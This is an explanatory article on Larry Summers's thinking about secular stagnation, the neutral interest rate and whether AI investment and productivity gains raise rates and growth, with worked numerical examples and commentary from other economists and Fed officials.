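# Larry Summers on AI, productivity growth, interest rates and secular stagnation

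## Secular stagnation and the neutral interest rate

Secular stagnation is a lasting ("secular") rather than cyclical condition in which desired saving exceeds desired investment, so that normal interest rates leave demand too weak for full employment. The American economist Alvin Hansen proposed the idea in the 1930s, and Larry Summers revived it in 2013 to explain why rich economies were recovering so slowly from the financial crisis. At the time, Summers counted digital technology among the causes, but about a decade later he was naming investment in artificial intelligence among the forces pushing interest rates up.

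Summers was US Treasury Secretary under Bill Clinton, taught economics at Harvard for decades and worked as a paid contributor to Bloomberg TV. He also sat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 until 19 November 2025, when he resigned after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (2025). The seat made him one of the few people directly involved in OpenAI's main decisions on artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI's board after release of emails*. It also gave him a financial interest, with a tax filing on ProPublica's site listing $143,702 in pay for him as a director.

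### From Hansen to Summers

In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, Hansen (1939) tried to explain why American unemployment stayed so high through the 1930s. He argued that a market economy reaches full employment only when investment is large enough to fill the gap between what people consume and what the economy could produce with everyone at work. In the nineteenth century, inventions, new territory and population growth had all created opportunities for investment. By 1938 the frontier had closed, and population growth had fallen from 16 million people in the 1920s to a pace of half that in the 1930s. Slower population growth mattered for investment because a growing population needs houses, which require a lot of capital, while an ageing one buys more personal services, which require little.

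That left invention, which Hansen also doubted. Some inventions save capital instead of using it, and no new industry on the scale of the railway or the car had appeared during the 1930s. He didn't expect cheap credit to help much, since firms consider the profit they expect from a new investment before the cost of borrowing. He thought the result would be "sick recoveries which die in their infancy".

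The stagnation Hansen predicted didn't happen. Wartime deficits absorbed the excess saving, and unemployment fell from 11% in 1940 to about 1% in 1942. The baby boom and the building of the suburbs followed. In *Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy*, Summers (2016) called Hansen "completely wrong" about his own period, but thought he had been a couple of generations early.

The revival began with a short speech at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on 8 November 2013. Summers (2013) pointed out that the financial panic had ended by late 2009, yet four years later the share of American adults in work had not risen and GDP had fallen further behind its potential. He compared a panic to a power cut. Output collapses while the electricity is off, but once it returns, factories should run harder than before to refill their stocks. No such rebound followed the crisis. Before the crisis, even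 a huge housing bubble had not overheated the economy. Summers suggested, while allowing that this might "all be madness", that both facts could be explained if, from about the mid-2000s, full employment had required a short-term real interest rate as low as -2% or -3%.

### How a negative neutral rate causes trouble

Summers was talking about the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. In real terms (after inflation), it is the rate at which desired saving equals desired investment at full employment. Central banks, however, set a nominal rate, and they can hardly push it below a floor near zero, called the lower bound, because people can hold banknotes instead, which pay no interest but keep their nominal value. Summers guessed in 2016 that this floor might be a few tenths of a percentage point below zero, which is too little to matter much in a recession.

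An illustrative example, with invented numbers, makes the mechanism easier to follow. Let r be the real interest rate in percent, and measure saving and investment demand (what firms, households and governments want to spend on buildings, equipment and software) in percent of GDP at full employment:

- saving = 20 + 0.5r
- investment = 18 - 0.5r

A higher real interest rate encourages saving and discourages investment. Saving and investment both equal 19% of GDP when the real rate is -2%, so that is the real neutral rate. If inflation is 1%, the nominal neutral rate is -1%, which the central bank cannot reach. If it cuts its rate only to zero, the real rate is -1%, and people want to save 19.5% of GDP while firms want to invest only 18.5%.

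When spending falls 1% of GDP short of what the economy can produce, firms cut output and jobs, and incomes drop until people no longer want to save more than firms want to invest. Summers (2015) described this adjustment in *Reflections on Secular Stagnation*, where lower income balances saving and investment because the interest rate can't. Falling prices do harm in this situation, although in many textbook models they help an economy recover. If inflation were zero instead of 1%, the lowest possible real rate would be 0%, and the gap in the example would double to 2% of GDP.

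Higher inflation would solve the problem in this example. At 2% inflation, the nominal neutral rate would be zero, which the central bank could just reach. Some economists have proposed inflation targets of 3% or 4% for this reason. Summers saw merit in the argument but thought the idea was dangerous. Once a central bank had accepted 4%, he asked, why not 6% or 8%? Few countries have kept inflation stable in the high single digits, where it tends to climb further. He also doubted that projects worth doing only at a real rate of -2% were worth encouraging. He preferred public investment, such as in airports, which raises demand at any given interest rate.

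The American economy did recover, and the Federal Reserve started raising rates at the end of 2015, but Summers argued that the Fed would have too little room to cut them in the next recession. In the nine easing cycles since 1960 that he tabulated, the Fed had cut its real policy rate by about 5 percentage points on average. In 2016 investors expected a nominal rate of about 2% when the next downturn arrived. A low but positive neutral rate therefore leaves an economy exposed, even in years when the lower bound isn't binding.

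### The causes, digital technology among them

Why would saving rise and investment demand fall for decades? Summers gave slightly different lists on different occasions, but four items recur.

The first cause is slow population growth, as it was for Hansen. A labour force that has stopped growing needs no additional offices, machines or homes. Another is rising inequality, which increases total saving because the rich save a larger share of their income.

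The other two causes have to do with technology. Capital goods, above all computers, have become cheaper, so a given amount of saving now buys far more equipment. In the IMF's magazine Finance & Development (2020), Summers observed that a $500 iPhone had more computing power than a Cray supercomputer of a generation earlier. He added that steadily falling prices give firms a reason to delay purchases. This argument holds only if firms do not respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that their total spending rises, an assumption Summers left unstated. Otherwise, cheaper capital goods raise investment demand instead of lowering it.

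Summers uses the word "demassification" to describe how digital technology lets the economy produce with less physical capital. He wrote in 2020 that online shopping had reduced the need for shopping malls, and that cloud computing had reduced the need for office space by doing away with filing cabinets. In the 2016 lecture he cited someone in real estate who said that a good law firm used to plan for 1,300 square feet per lawyer, and that some were now aiming for less than 600. In 2015 he compared Sony and Snapchat to show that great wealth no longer required large investment. Sony, with its factories and tens of thousands of employees, was worth $18 billion, while Snapchat, whose staff and machines would have fitted into the lecture room, was about to be valued at $19 billion.

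Between 2013 and 2020, Summers listed digital technology among the causes of stagnation. His 2016 list also included slower technological progress as a reason for weak investment, because an economy expected to grow slowly needs less new capital. On this reasoning, the effect of a new technology depends on how much growth firms expect from it and how much physical capital it requires, which was far more for the railway than for Snapchat.

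The evidence for demassification is thin compared with that for ageing. Summers mostly offered anecdotes, plus the observation that the weight of goods per dollar of GDP has long been falling. The anecdotes cover only the savings in physical capital. Cloud storage replaced filing cabinets, but it runs on data centres, which are large pieces of physical capital and don't appear in the 2020 article. Whether the savings on offices and malls outweighed the spending on servers can't be determined from examples alone.

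### How far the neutral rate fell

Summers and Łukasz Rachel, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the most ambitious attempt to quantify the theory. The neutral rate is hard to measure for a single open economy because saving can flow abroad, so the rate depends on exchange rates and conditions elsewhere. Rachel and Summers therefore treated all the advanced economies as one. They could justify this because the bloc's combined current account, its balance with the rest of the world, had stayed within a range of less than 1.5% of GDP since the 1970s.

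They estimated that this bloc's real neutral rate had fallen by about 3 percentage points since the 1970s, to around zero, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Secular Stagnation and the Decline in Real Interest Rates* (2019). If real rates had not fallen, desired saving would have exceeded desired investment by 9 to 14% of GDP.

Rachel and Summers also asked how the neutral rate would have moved without government support. Over the period, public debt in these countries rose from about 20% to 70% of GDP, spending on old-age pensions from 4% to 7%, and spending on health care for the old from 2% to 5%. These increases raise the neutral rate because government borrowing absorbs saving, and people who can count on a pension and medical care have less reason to save. Using earlier estimates of how such policies affect interest rates, Rachel and Summers calculated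 that the extra debt alone had raised real rates by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, and that pensions and health care had added about as much again or slightly more. They then built two models of household behaviour, one centred on saving for retirement and the other on saving against bad luck, which gave a combined effect of 3.5 to 4 points. Without these policies, the neutral rate would have fallen by nearly 7 points, to well below zero.

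In the earlier example with invented numbers, if the government borrows 3% of GDP and households don't save more in response, the saving left for private investment is 17 + 0.5r, and the real neutral rate rises from -2% to +1%. Anyone who looked only at the interest rate would think the economy was healthy.

The 3-point fall is better supported than the rest of the 7-point figure. It is estimated from actual interest rates and economic performance, and other researchers found declines of similar size. Rachel and Thomas Smith, a colleague at the Bank of England, had earlier put the global fall at about 4 points between 1980 and 2015. The remaining 3.5 to 4 points are an estimate of how much further rates would have fallen if governments had not expanded their debts and pensions. This can't be observed directly, and the estimate depends on how strongly a rise in debt moves interest rates, which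 is hard to measure. It is much more certain that government debt raises rates than by how much. A rise in real rates during a period of heavy government borrowing is therefore not enough to show that private investment has revived.

### Gordon's slow growth and Rogoff's debt supercycle

Robert Gordon, an economist who studies productivity, agreed that growth was weak but attributed it to the supply side. He argued that the economy's capacity grows slowly, whatever happens to demand, because the great inventions, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, came in the late nineteenth century, and computers and the internet have done much less to raise output per hour worked.

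Summers replied with a test from introductory economics. If a bad harvest makes apples scarce, their price goes up, but if people lose their taste for apples, the quantity sold and the price both go down. Since inflation had been falling across the industrial world while growth disappointed, weak demand had to be a large part of the cause. In 2020 he added that poor productivity growth should have pushed down the prices of shares and houses, but they had soared.

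This is a good argument that supply is not the whole explanation, and Summers claimed no more than that. He accepted that something had gone badly wrong with productivity, because growth was poor even though unemployment was low. He also conceded in 2015 that supply and demand are much harder to separate for a whole economy than for apples, because firms that expect slow growth invest less. The slow productivity growth Gordon describes can therefore be one cause of the weak investment demand Summers describes.

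The two accounts differ on what a productive new technology would do. If capacity is the constraint, anything that raises output per hour raises growth. Summers said in 2015 that when an economy is short of demand, reforms that only increase supply would not raise output and would add to the downward pressure on prices. By the same logic, a new technology would help such an economy only to the extent that it also led people to invest or spend more.

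Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard colleague of Summers, disputed the diagnosis. He argued that the low rates after 2008 were mainly the aftermath of a debt supercycle, a long build-up of debt that ends in a financial crisis. Recovery from such a crisis is slow because households, banks and firms spend years repairing their finances. Rogoff (2024), in *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation*, noted that the real yield on ten-year US inflation-indexed bonds fell by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012. Ageing and inequality change too slowly to explain such a rapid fall. He also used centuries of data on real interest rates in eight countries, which he had assembled with two co-authors. In those data rates drift down by only 1 to 2 percentage points per century, with long swings in both directions, and before the Second World War neither growth nor demography has the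 relation to interest rates that the stagnation theory requires.

Summers had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2016. He said the supercycle was "a good story for 2011", but not for a time when financial conditions had long since returned to normal. He added that real rates had been falling for 20 to 30 years, and that extending the pre-2007 trend would have predicted roughly their 2016 level even without a crisis.

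Summers and Rogoff both relied partly on data from the same bonds. Summers extended the trend from before the crisis, while Rogoff looked at the drop that followed. The United States has issued these bonds only since the late 1990s, and few people traded them at first, so Summers's trend rests on less than a decade of data. His international series, which starts in 1987, also slopes downward, however. Rogoff better explains the sudden fall, but he has more trouble explaining why yields stayed low for so long. The real ten-year yield averaged about zero from 2012 to 2021, when the worst of the debt repair in the United States was long over.

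Real rates then rose sharply, which Rogoff took as a sign that the stagnation theory might fail as it had in Hansen's day. The possible reasons he listed for the rise included record public and private debt, spending on defence and the green transition, and the cost of caring for the very old. He did not list investment in AI, but Summers, who also came to think that the stagnation had ended, did.

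## Does AI raise the neutral interest rate?

In early 2024 Summers began arguing that the neutral rate had risen well above the Federal Reserve's estimate, and by that spring he was citing AI as one reason. The mechanism by which AI would raise the rate is sound, and by 2026 AI spending was large enough to matter. But AI was a minor part of his case. He didn't estimate how much it contributed, and the other factors in his calculation add up to his estimate without it.

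### Summers's statements, 2024 to 2026

At the Economic Club of New York (2024) in January, Summers tried to explain why American growth had barely slowed even though the Fed had raised its rate by more than 5 percentage points since March 2022. He attributed this partly to a higher neutral rate, which he put at 1.5% in real terms. He said it had risen because of larger government deficits, green investment, and a population that was already old and therefore running down its savings. He did not include AI investment. In March he told Bloomberg (2024) that the nominal neutral rate was closer to the 4s than to the 2s. The Fed's estimate was then 2.5%.

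Summers brought AI into the argument that spring. Milan Singh, in *Larry Summers isn’t worried about secular stagnation anymore*, quoted him as calling stagnation "not the right paradigm now", after the pandemic and the stimulus. Summers pointed to more investment in green energy and resilience, and "prospectively a big increase in energy and compute investment related to AI". His slides for a Hoover Institution conference, Summers (2024), *Is US Monetary Policy Restrictive?*, also include a page on AI investment, alongside pages on deficits, immigration, household wealth and the green transition.

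At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting in June 2024, *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lawrence H. Summers*, Summers put the nominal neutral rate at 4.5%, citing deficits, climate investment and resilience investment. He took the term premium, the extra yield investors normally want for lending for ten years instead of overnight, to be 1.2 percentage points, which gives a ten-year Treasury yield of 5.7%. The actual yield was about 4.3% early that month, according to The Edge Malaysia. AI came up later in the meeting, but as a question about productivity.

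That August, *‘I’ve got to give the Fed credit,’ Larry Summers says* (Anstey, 2024) reported that Summers cited investment demand for "advanced technology" as well as the green economy. His fullest version of the argument dates from the same month and appears in *Reflections on Central Bank Communication* (Summers, 2025), a chapter with Christopher Ong and Andrew Sacher. The chapter puts the nominal neutral rate at around 4%, up from 2.5% before the pandemic, and says that "AI is adding meaningfully to investment" and that saving and investment might be coming back into balance.

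A year later Summers was more specific about data centres. *Larry Summers Slams Scott Bessent For Publicly Prescribing Monetary Policy* (Shanthi M, 2025) reported an August post on X in which he listed data-centre spending, budget deficits, a smaller trade deficit and higher asset prices as reasons for a higher neutral rate. A smaller trade deficit means less foreign saving flows into the country, and people who feel richer because asset prices have risen save less. In October 2025 he told Zeballos-Roig, a reporter at Quartz, that the neutral rate was "closer to 4%", and in April 2026 Semafor's *Larry Summers’ new chart sounds the inflation alarm* gave his estimate as 4.5%.

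Summers's estimate of the neutral rate stayed between about 4% and 4.5% for two years, while the capital spending of the largest data-centre owners roughly quadrupled. If AI had been driving his estimate, the estimate should have risen, unless something else was pulling it down.

### Reaching 4% without AI

Summers explained how he reached his figure to an audience of mortgage bankers in October 2025 (Mortgage Professional America, 2025). He started from a pre-pandemic neutral rate of 2.5% and added about 0.75 points because inflation had settled higher, which takes the nominal rate to 3.25%. He then added at least one point to the real rate for more government debt, budget deficits larger by 2 or 3% of GDP, greater wealth and looser financial conditions, bringing the total to 4.25% or more. He did not list AI as a factor.

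In their 2024 chapter, Ong, Sacher and Summers estimated that raising the deficit by 3% of GDP may add 1.5 percentage points to the real interest rate. By that rule, deficits larger by 2 to 3% of GDP add 1 to 1.5 points on their own, which puts the nominal neutral rate between 4.25% and 4.75%. AI investment could still be pushing rates up while ageing or something else holds them down, but the total can be explained without AI.

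The breakdown also shows that Summers and the Fed were further apart in nominal terms than in real ones. If inflation before the pandemic was about 2%, his October figures imply a real neutral rate of around 1.5%, the number he had used in January 2024. Subtracting the Fed's 2% inflation target from its nominal 3%, which Semafor reported in April 2026, gives a real rate of about 1%. Summers's real rate is not unusual, since it falls between the real neutral rates estimated by two of the Fed system's own models. Citadel Securities' *Some Macro Thoughts AI Will Displace…The Fed’s View of Neutral* put the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate at about 1.1% in 2026 and the Lubik-Matthes estimate at about 2.1%. Much of Summers's disagreement with the Fed was about whether inflation would return to 2%.

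Summers himself noted that if the economy keeps growing when the Fed's rate is above 5%, the neutral rate may be high, or spending may respond less to interest rates than it used to. In his slides he gave several reasons for the second possibility, including that companies now buy shorter-lived equipment, for which borrowing costs matter less. In January 2024 he said he had been "somewhat guilty", in his years of stressing secular stagnation, of explaining too much by movements in the neutral rate. He now thought that some of what he had taken in 2018 or 2019 as a sign of a neutral rate near zero was spending that did not react to low rates. This weakens his evidence that the neutral rate has risen, and also some of his earlier evidence that it had fallen.

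### AI spending as investment demand

Leaving aside Summers's totals, the argument that AI raises the neutral interest rate holds only if AI adds to investment demand, saving does not rise to match, and the extra investment lasts.

The first can be put into the earlier example with invented numbers, in which saving was 20 + 0.5r percent of GDP, investment was 18 - 0.5r, and the real neutral rate was -2%. Suppose that companies now want to spend an additional 2% of GDP on data centres, chips and power supply, whatever the interest rate:

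- saving = 20 + 0.5r
- investment = 20 - 0.5r

The real neutral rate rises to 0%, where saving and investment both equal 20% of GDP. With inflation at 1%, the nominal neutral rate rises from -1%, which the central bank could not reach, to +1%, which it can, so the stagnation ends. Half of the money for the data centres comes from extra saving, which rises from 19% to 20% of GDP. The other half comes from other investment, which falls from 19% to 18% of GDP because borrowing costs more.

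In the example, each 1% of GDP moves the neutral rate by a full point, which is too much. The rule in the 2024 chapter implies half a point. In remarks quoted in *Stephen Miran on Tariffs and National Savings* (2025), Miran, then a Fed governor, used nearly 0.4 points, an average of the estimates that Rachel and Summers had collected. On these figures, AI investment of 2% of GDP would raise the real neutral rate by 0.8 to 1 point. Both estimates are for government deficits, so applying them to data centres assumes that a dollar borrowed by Microsoft competes for savings in the same way as one borrowed by the Treasury.

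Summers and his co-authors called AI's contribution meaningful in 2024, citing as evidence that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would raise their capital spending by $52 billion that year, or 37%. That increase is about 0.2% of American GDP, enough to raise the neutral rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same chapter quoted an estimate that the green transition offered more than $3 trillion a year in investment opportunities worldwide. AI therefore explained little about interest rates in 2024, though it was reasonable to forecast that it would raise them later.

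The table Summers used in 2024 forecast that the four companies would spend $210 billion in 2025, but they spent about $410 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). For 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These total as much as $740 billion, or roughly 2.3% of American GDP, up from 0.5% in 2023. If all of the increase counted as US investment demand, it would raise the real neutral rate by about 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

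Not all of this spending counts. The four companies also build abroad, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Many of the chips are imported, as the Harvard economist Jason Furman pointed out in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*. When an American company buys a chip made in Taiwan, the order creates work in Taiwan, and the money in effect comes from foreign saving. The purchase still uses up some of the world's saving, so it raises interest rates slightly everywhere instead of raising American rates a lot. However, companies other than these four are also building data centres.

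Housing is harder to interpret. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded in August that data-centre investment was pushing rates up, but that weaker housing investment was offsetting this for now. If people are building fewer houses for reasons unrelated to interest rates, such as slower population growth, the decline offsets some of the data-centre investment and the neutral rate rises less. If they are building fewer because mortgages have become expensive, the decline is a result of the higher rate, like the drop from 19% to 18% in the example. Furman was describing the second case when he said that without the data-centre boom, interest rates would probably have been lower and real-estate investment higher.

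### Expected growth

AI could also raise interest rates without anyone building anything. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. A standard formula for the real interest rate in the long run describes this:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, the return they would want for waiting even if their incomes never grew. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and growth of 1% a year, the real rate is 2.5%. If AI raised expected growth to 2%, the real rate would be 4%. The size of the effect depends heavily on γ, and economists disagree about its value. An extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by 1 point if γ is 1 and by 2 points if γ is 2.

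Summers did not use this channel in the statements above. Whenever he named AI as a reason for higher rates, he meant spending on AI. He came closest in 2016, when he listed slow technological progress among the causes of weak investment, which implies that faster progress would strengthen investment. At the Hoover conference, the economist Mickey Levy argued that faster growth and productivity had raised the return on capital and, with it, American real interest rates.

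The evidence for the growth channel is weak so far. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond manager PIMCO, found "no consistent evidence that rates have risen in response to AI developments". It drew partly on event-based analysis, which looks at how bond yields move around particular pieces of news. This method suits the growth channel well, because a surprisingly capable new model should change growth expectations within days. It is less informative about investment demand, because data-centre budgets build up over years and their effect on yields is hard to separate from the effects of deficits and Fed decisions.

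The formula also assumes that savers share in the growth. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and threaten his own job has good reason to save more.

### Whether saving catches up, and whether the effect lasts

That worker is one reason to doubt the second premise, that saving will not rise to match. Another is inequality, which Summers listed among the causes of stagnation. Brookings' *Hutchins Roundup* reported the argument that AI could increase inequality, and so add to savings and lower the neutral rate.

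The AI boom has probably reduced saving so far, because rising share prices make households feel wealthier and spend more. Furman and the Minneapolis Fed both described this extra spending in the United States. It would fade if share prices stopped rising, unlike a lasting shift of income towards the owners of capital.

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, doubted that the higher rates would last, whatever caused them. Singh cited his argument that real rates on government bonds had declined steadily around the world since the 1980s, and that neither COVID nor inflation had reversed this. To the extent that higher incomes and older populations caused the decline, he saw "higher rates as an interlude". Summers and Blanchard disagree about the effect of ageing on rates. People save most in the years before they retire, so a population approaching retirement pushes rates down.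 Summers argued that the United States had passed this stage and that its retired people were now drawing on their savings. Michael Peters and Marnix Amand, economists at Yale whom Singh interviewed, thought an older population would continue to hold down investment because it starts fewer firms.

Since then the evidence has moved somewhat against Blanchard. By October 2026 government bond yields had risen around the world, in some cases to levels last seen before the financial crisis, according to *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. But those are nominal yields, they partly reflect heavy government borrowing, and a few years is a short time compared with a four-decade decline. In 2024 Summers guessed that secular stagnation had been "a phase", but he called this "quite uncertain".

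The third premise requires AI investment to continue at the same share of GDP every year, because the level of that investment holds the neutral rate up. In the example, if companies finish their data centres and spend nothing more, investment demand returns to 18 - 0.5r and the neutral rate to -2%. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so some of the spending has to recur, but how much depends on how the boom develops.

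### Warsh and the order of events

Kevin Warsh, by contrast, argued before becoming chair of the Fed in 2026 that AI could become a powerful disinflationary force, according to Schmedders (2026), in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices rise more slowly and the Fed can cut rates without overheating the economy.

Several of his colleagues emphasised the demand side. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said in February 2026 that AI investment might be driving up the neutral rate, while the boost to productivity could take 5 to 10 years, according to a table of officials' remarks by Yardeni Research (2026). The same month, Cook (2026), a Fed governor, thought that AI investment might already have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, according to Newsquawk's summary, *Fed's Cook (voter) says neutral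 rate could fall over time*. That increase could reverse once the productivity gains arrived more fully, or if AI increased income inequality.

Warsh's and Summers's arguments don't strictly contradict each other. AI could both raise the real neutral rate and lower inflation, the other part of the nominal rate. But the fall in inflation would be temporary, because a central bank that aims for 2% inflation will eventually steer it back to 2%. Cheaper production would then no longer justify a lower interest rate, while the real neutral rate would stay higher for as long as the investment lasts.

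In the short run, it matters more whether supply or demand rises first. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned in *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026* that a lasting rise in productivity growth would make the country richer but could create tension over interest rates. Few people expected productivity growth to pick up after 1995, so when it did, supply ran ahead of demand and the Fed could mostly leave rates alone. But by 1999 households and companies were spending in anticipation of further gains, and the Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% in under a year, although part of that only reversed the emergency cuts of 1998. An AI boom looks more like 1999, because everybody expects it and companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

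By October 2026 Warsh was saying something similar. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok, he said central banks had to treat AI investment as a shock that clearly affects demand before supply, 凤凰网 reported. Mārtiņš Kazaks of the European Central Bank called AI investment a key reason for the rising cost of capital. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, thought the neutral rate had already risen but could not say by how much. The Bank of Japan cited AI-related demand as one reason for its recent rate increases. The Fed and the European Central Bank had also raised rates in September.

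Summers told the mortgage bankers in October 2025 that rates were "considerably more likely to rise than fall from here". The Fed then cut rates twice more that year, so he was early at best. The Fed's rate increase in September 2026 fits his view that the neutral rate is higher than the Fed believed, but it can't show how much of that is due to AI, because governments were also borrowing heavily. The Minneapolis Fed had found in August that lower inflation from AI was possible but not yet evident, so Warsh's original case for lower rates still depended on future productivity gains. He was due to open a conference on AI's economic effects at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November (Duprey 2026, *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy*).

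## How far and how soon AI could raise productivity growth

Summers, like Warsh, expected AI to raise productivity growth a great deal, but in 2024 he thought this would take years. By September 2025 he was more optimistic about the timing, though he gave no growth rate or date. US data up to the autumn of 2026 fit his earlier view better.

### How Summers's view of the timing changed

At a conference in Hong Kong in March 2024, Summers said he did not expect AI to "drive a productivity miracle in the next three to five years", according to *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace* (Daniel, 2024). He thought that over a generation AI could be the biggest event in economic history since the Industrial Revolution. He explained the delay by the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first absorbs labour and investment with little measured output, and raises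 measured productivity later.

Measured productivity growth can be too low while firms reorganise around AI and too high afterwards. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. Five of them then spend a year reorganising the work around AI, and output drops to 95. Measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics count all 100 employees' hours but leave out the new way of working that the five have built. If the reorganisation succeeds and the 100 employees produce 110 units the next year, measured productivity rises by 16%, although output is only 10% higher than at the start.

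Summers gave the example of the self-driving car. He said that tens if not hundreds of thousands of people had worked on it for years, and that no taxi or truck driver had yet lost a job to it.

At the Council on Foreign Relations that June, he again doubted that AI would transform productivity within the next few years, and he drew a comparison with the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, had recognised in 1995 that American productivity growth was speeding up. Summers said Greenspan was right, but that the gains came from companies' computer investments in the 1980s and had little to do with the internet. By that precedent, the AI investment that took off in 2023 would raise productivity in the 2030s.

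In September 2025 Summers told the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier that a new era of progress had quite probably begun. Greenspan had relied largely on anecdotes from companies, and Summers thought the anecdotes about AI were stronger and more widespread than those of 1995. He added that anecdotes had been plentiful at other times too, so a repeat of 1995 was not certain. Brunnermeier also asked about the Solow paradox, which refers to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Summers thought it was too early to call AI a similar paradox. Companies had been investing in computers for a decade or more when Solow made his remark, while the AI boom was in its second or third year.

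These statements are compatible only if a "productivity miracle" means something bigger than the boom of the 1990s. The acceleration Greenspan spotted was already under way, and it roughly doubled US productivity growth, from about 1.5% a year to about 3%. If AI had reached the same point in September 2025, growth should have picked up almost at once, well within the three to five years Summers had mentioned in 2024. He more likely changed his mind about the near term, which was reasonable given how much the models had improved in 18 months. His long-run view was already bold in June 2024, when he gave a 50% chance that history books written in 2300 would treat the groundwork for AI as the main story of 2020 to 2040, ahead of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

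### Why the gains could be large

Most inventions, such as a better lamp, speed up growth while people are adopting them, and then growth returns to its old rate. Summers expected more from AI mainly because, unlike fire, it can help to make better versions of itself.

In an October 2024 interview, *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (Walker, 2024), Summers guessed that within five years AI would be doing between 25% and 75% of the work that AI researchers were doing at the time. By September 2025, he said that leading AI companies expected to replace a substantial part of their programming and research staff within months. He thought this raised the chance of a sharp break in the pace of progress during the next decade, but he described himself as open to the idea rather than confident of it. He had learned about the technology partly from people at OpenAI, who have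 their own reasons to be optimistic.

AI could also speed up science in general. Summers had the highest hopes for the life sciences, and he expected much cheaper energy. The evidence that AI can speed up science has grown since he spoke. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) pointed to AI's use in protein research and its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. They expected AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, partly because it already appears to be speeding up research.

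Summers compared three lifetimes to show how much change he had in mind. His grandmother, who lived from about 1900 to the early 1970s, saw the arrival of electricity, indoor plumbing, radio and television. When she was born, nearly every woman could expect to lose a child, a nephew or a niece, but by the time she died this had become rare. Summers, born in 1954, has seen houses get bigger and computers and mobile phones appear. In 2024 he estimated that his grandmother had lived through three or four times as much fundamental change as he had. He saw a reasonable chance that his granddaughter's life would be more like his grandmother's.

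In making this comparison, Summers accepted much of Robert Gordon's view that the great inventions came early and that computers have done less, but he disagreed with Gordon about what comes next. The comparison also implies slower growth than it seems to. American output per hour grew by a little under 3% a year between the Second World War and 1973, the fastest long stretch of growth in his grandmother's lifetime. GDP misses much of what she gained, above all better child survival, but a return to her era would still mean productivity growth of 2 to 3% a year.

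AI researchers often expect far more. Summers told Brunnermeier that people at the cutting edge talked about 10% productivity growth and 25% unemployment. He said they would find his views too timid, while conventional economists would find them too bold. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, wrote that even economists excited about AI have in mind growth rising from 2% to 3% a year, while some technologists have in mind 10% for a decade and others 50% a year. Summers has not said where he stands between the economists and the technologists.

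### Why fast growth in one sector fades

Walker asked Summers whether AI could make the economy grow ten times faster than today. Productivity would then double about every four years, which Summers found "hard to imagine" because it takes time to put up a building or make a plan. He also argued that a sector that improves very fast tends to shrink as a share of the economy.

When a sector's productivity grows rapidly, its products become cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them unless they buy much more. Farming became far more productive, but people want only so much food. Summers also cited the work of the Yale economist William Nordhaus on lighting, which improved by 8 to 10% a year for many decades. Candlemaking was a significant industry in the nineteenth century, but nobody now thinks of lighting as an important part of the economy, even though it is plentiful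 enough for children to play baseball under floodlights.

Productivity growth in the whole economy is an average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of spending. Suppose a sector with 20% of spending grows by 10% a year and everything else by 2%. If the fast sector's share later falls to 11%, the total changes as follows:

- at first: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%
- later: 0.11 × 10% + 0.89 × 2% = 2.9%

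The fast sector is improving as quickly as before, but it makes up a smaller share of the economy. If that share keeps falling, total growth gradually slows towards 2%.

Whether the fast sector's share falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when something becomes cheaper. The following examples assume that the sector's relative price falls as quickly as its relative productivity rises. If each 1% fall in that price raises relative purchases by 0.5%, the sector's share drops from 20% to 11% in about 19 years. If purchases rise by exactly 1%, the share stays at 20% and the economy keeps growing at 3.6%. If they rise by 1.5%, the share climbs to about 34% over the same 19 years, and total growth reaches 4.7%.

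Summers mentioned this condition to Walker, and in 2025 he said that anyone highly confident about such elasticities in the very long run was probably making a mistake. So his argument gives a reason growth might slow again but doesn't establish that it will. The same uncertainty applies to his older claim that cheaper computers weakened investment demand.

Unlike lighting, AI could speed up work in most sectors at once. The effect on productivity growth then depends on how much AI can't speed up. Summers expected this remainder to consist of activities that involve other people or inherently take time, and he expected people to spend a growing share of their money on them.

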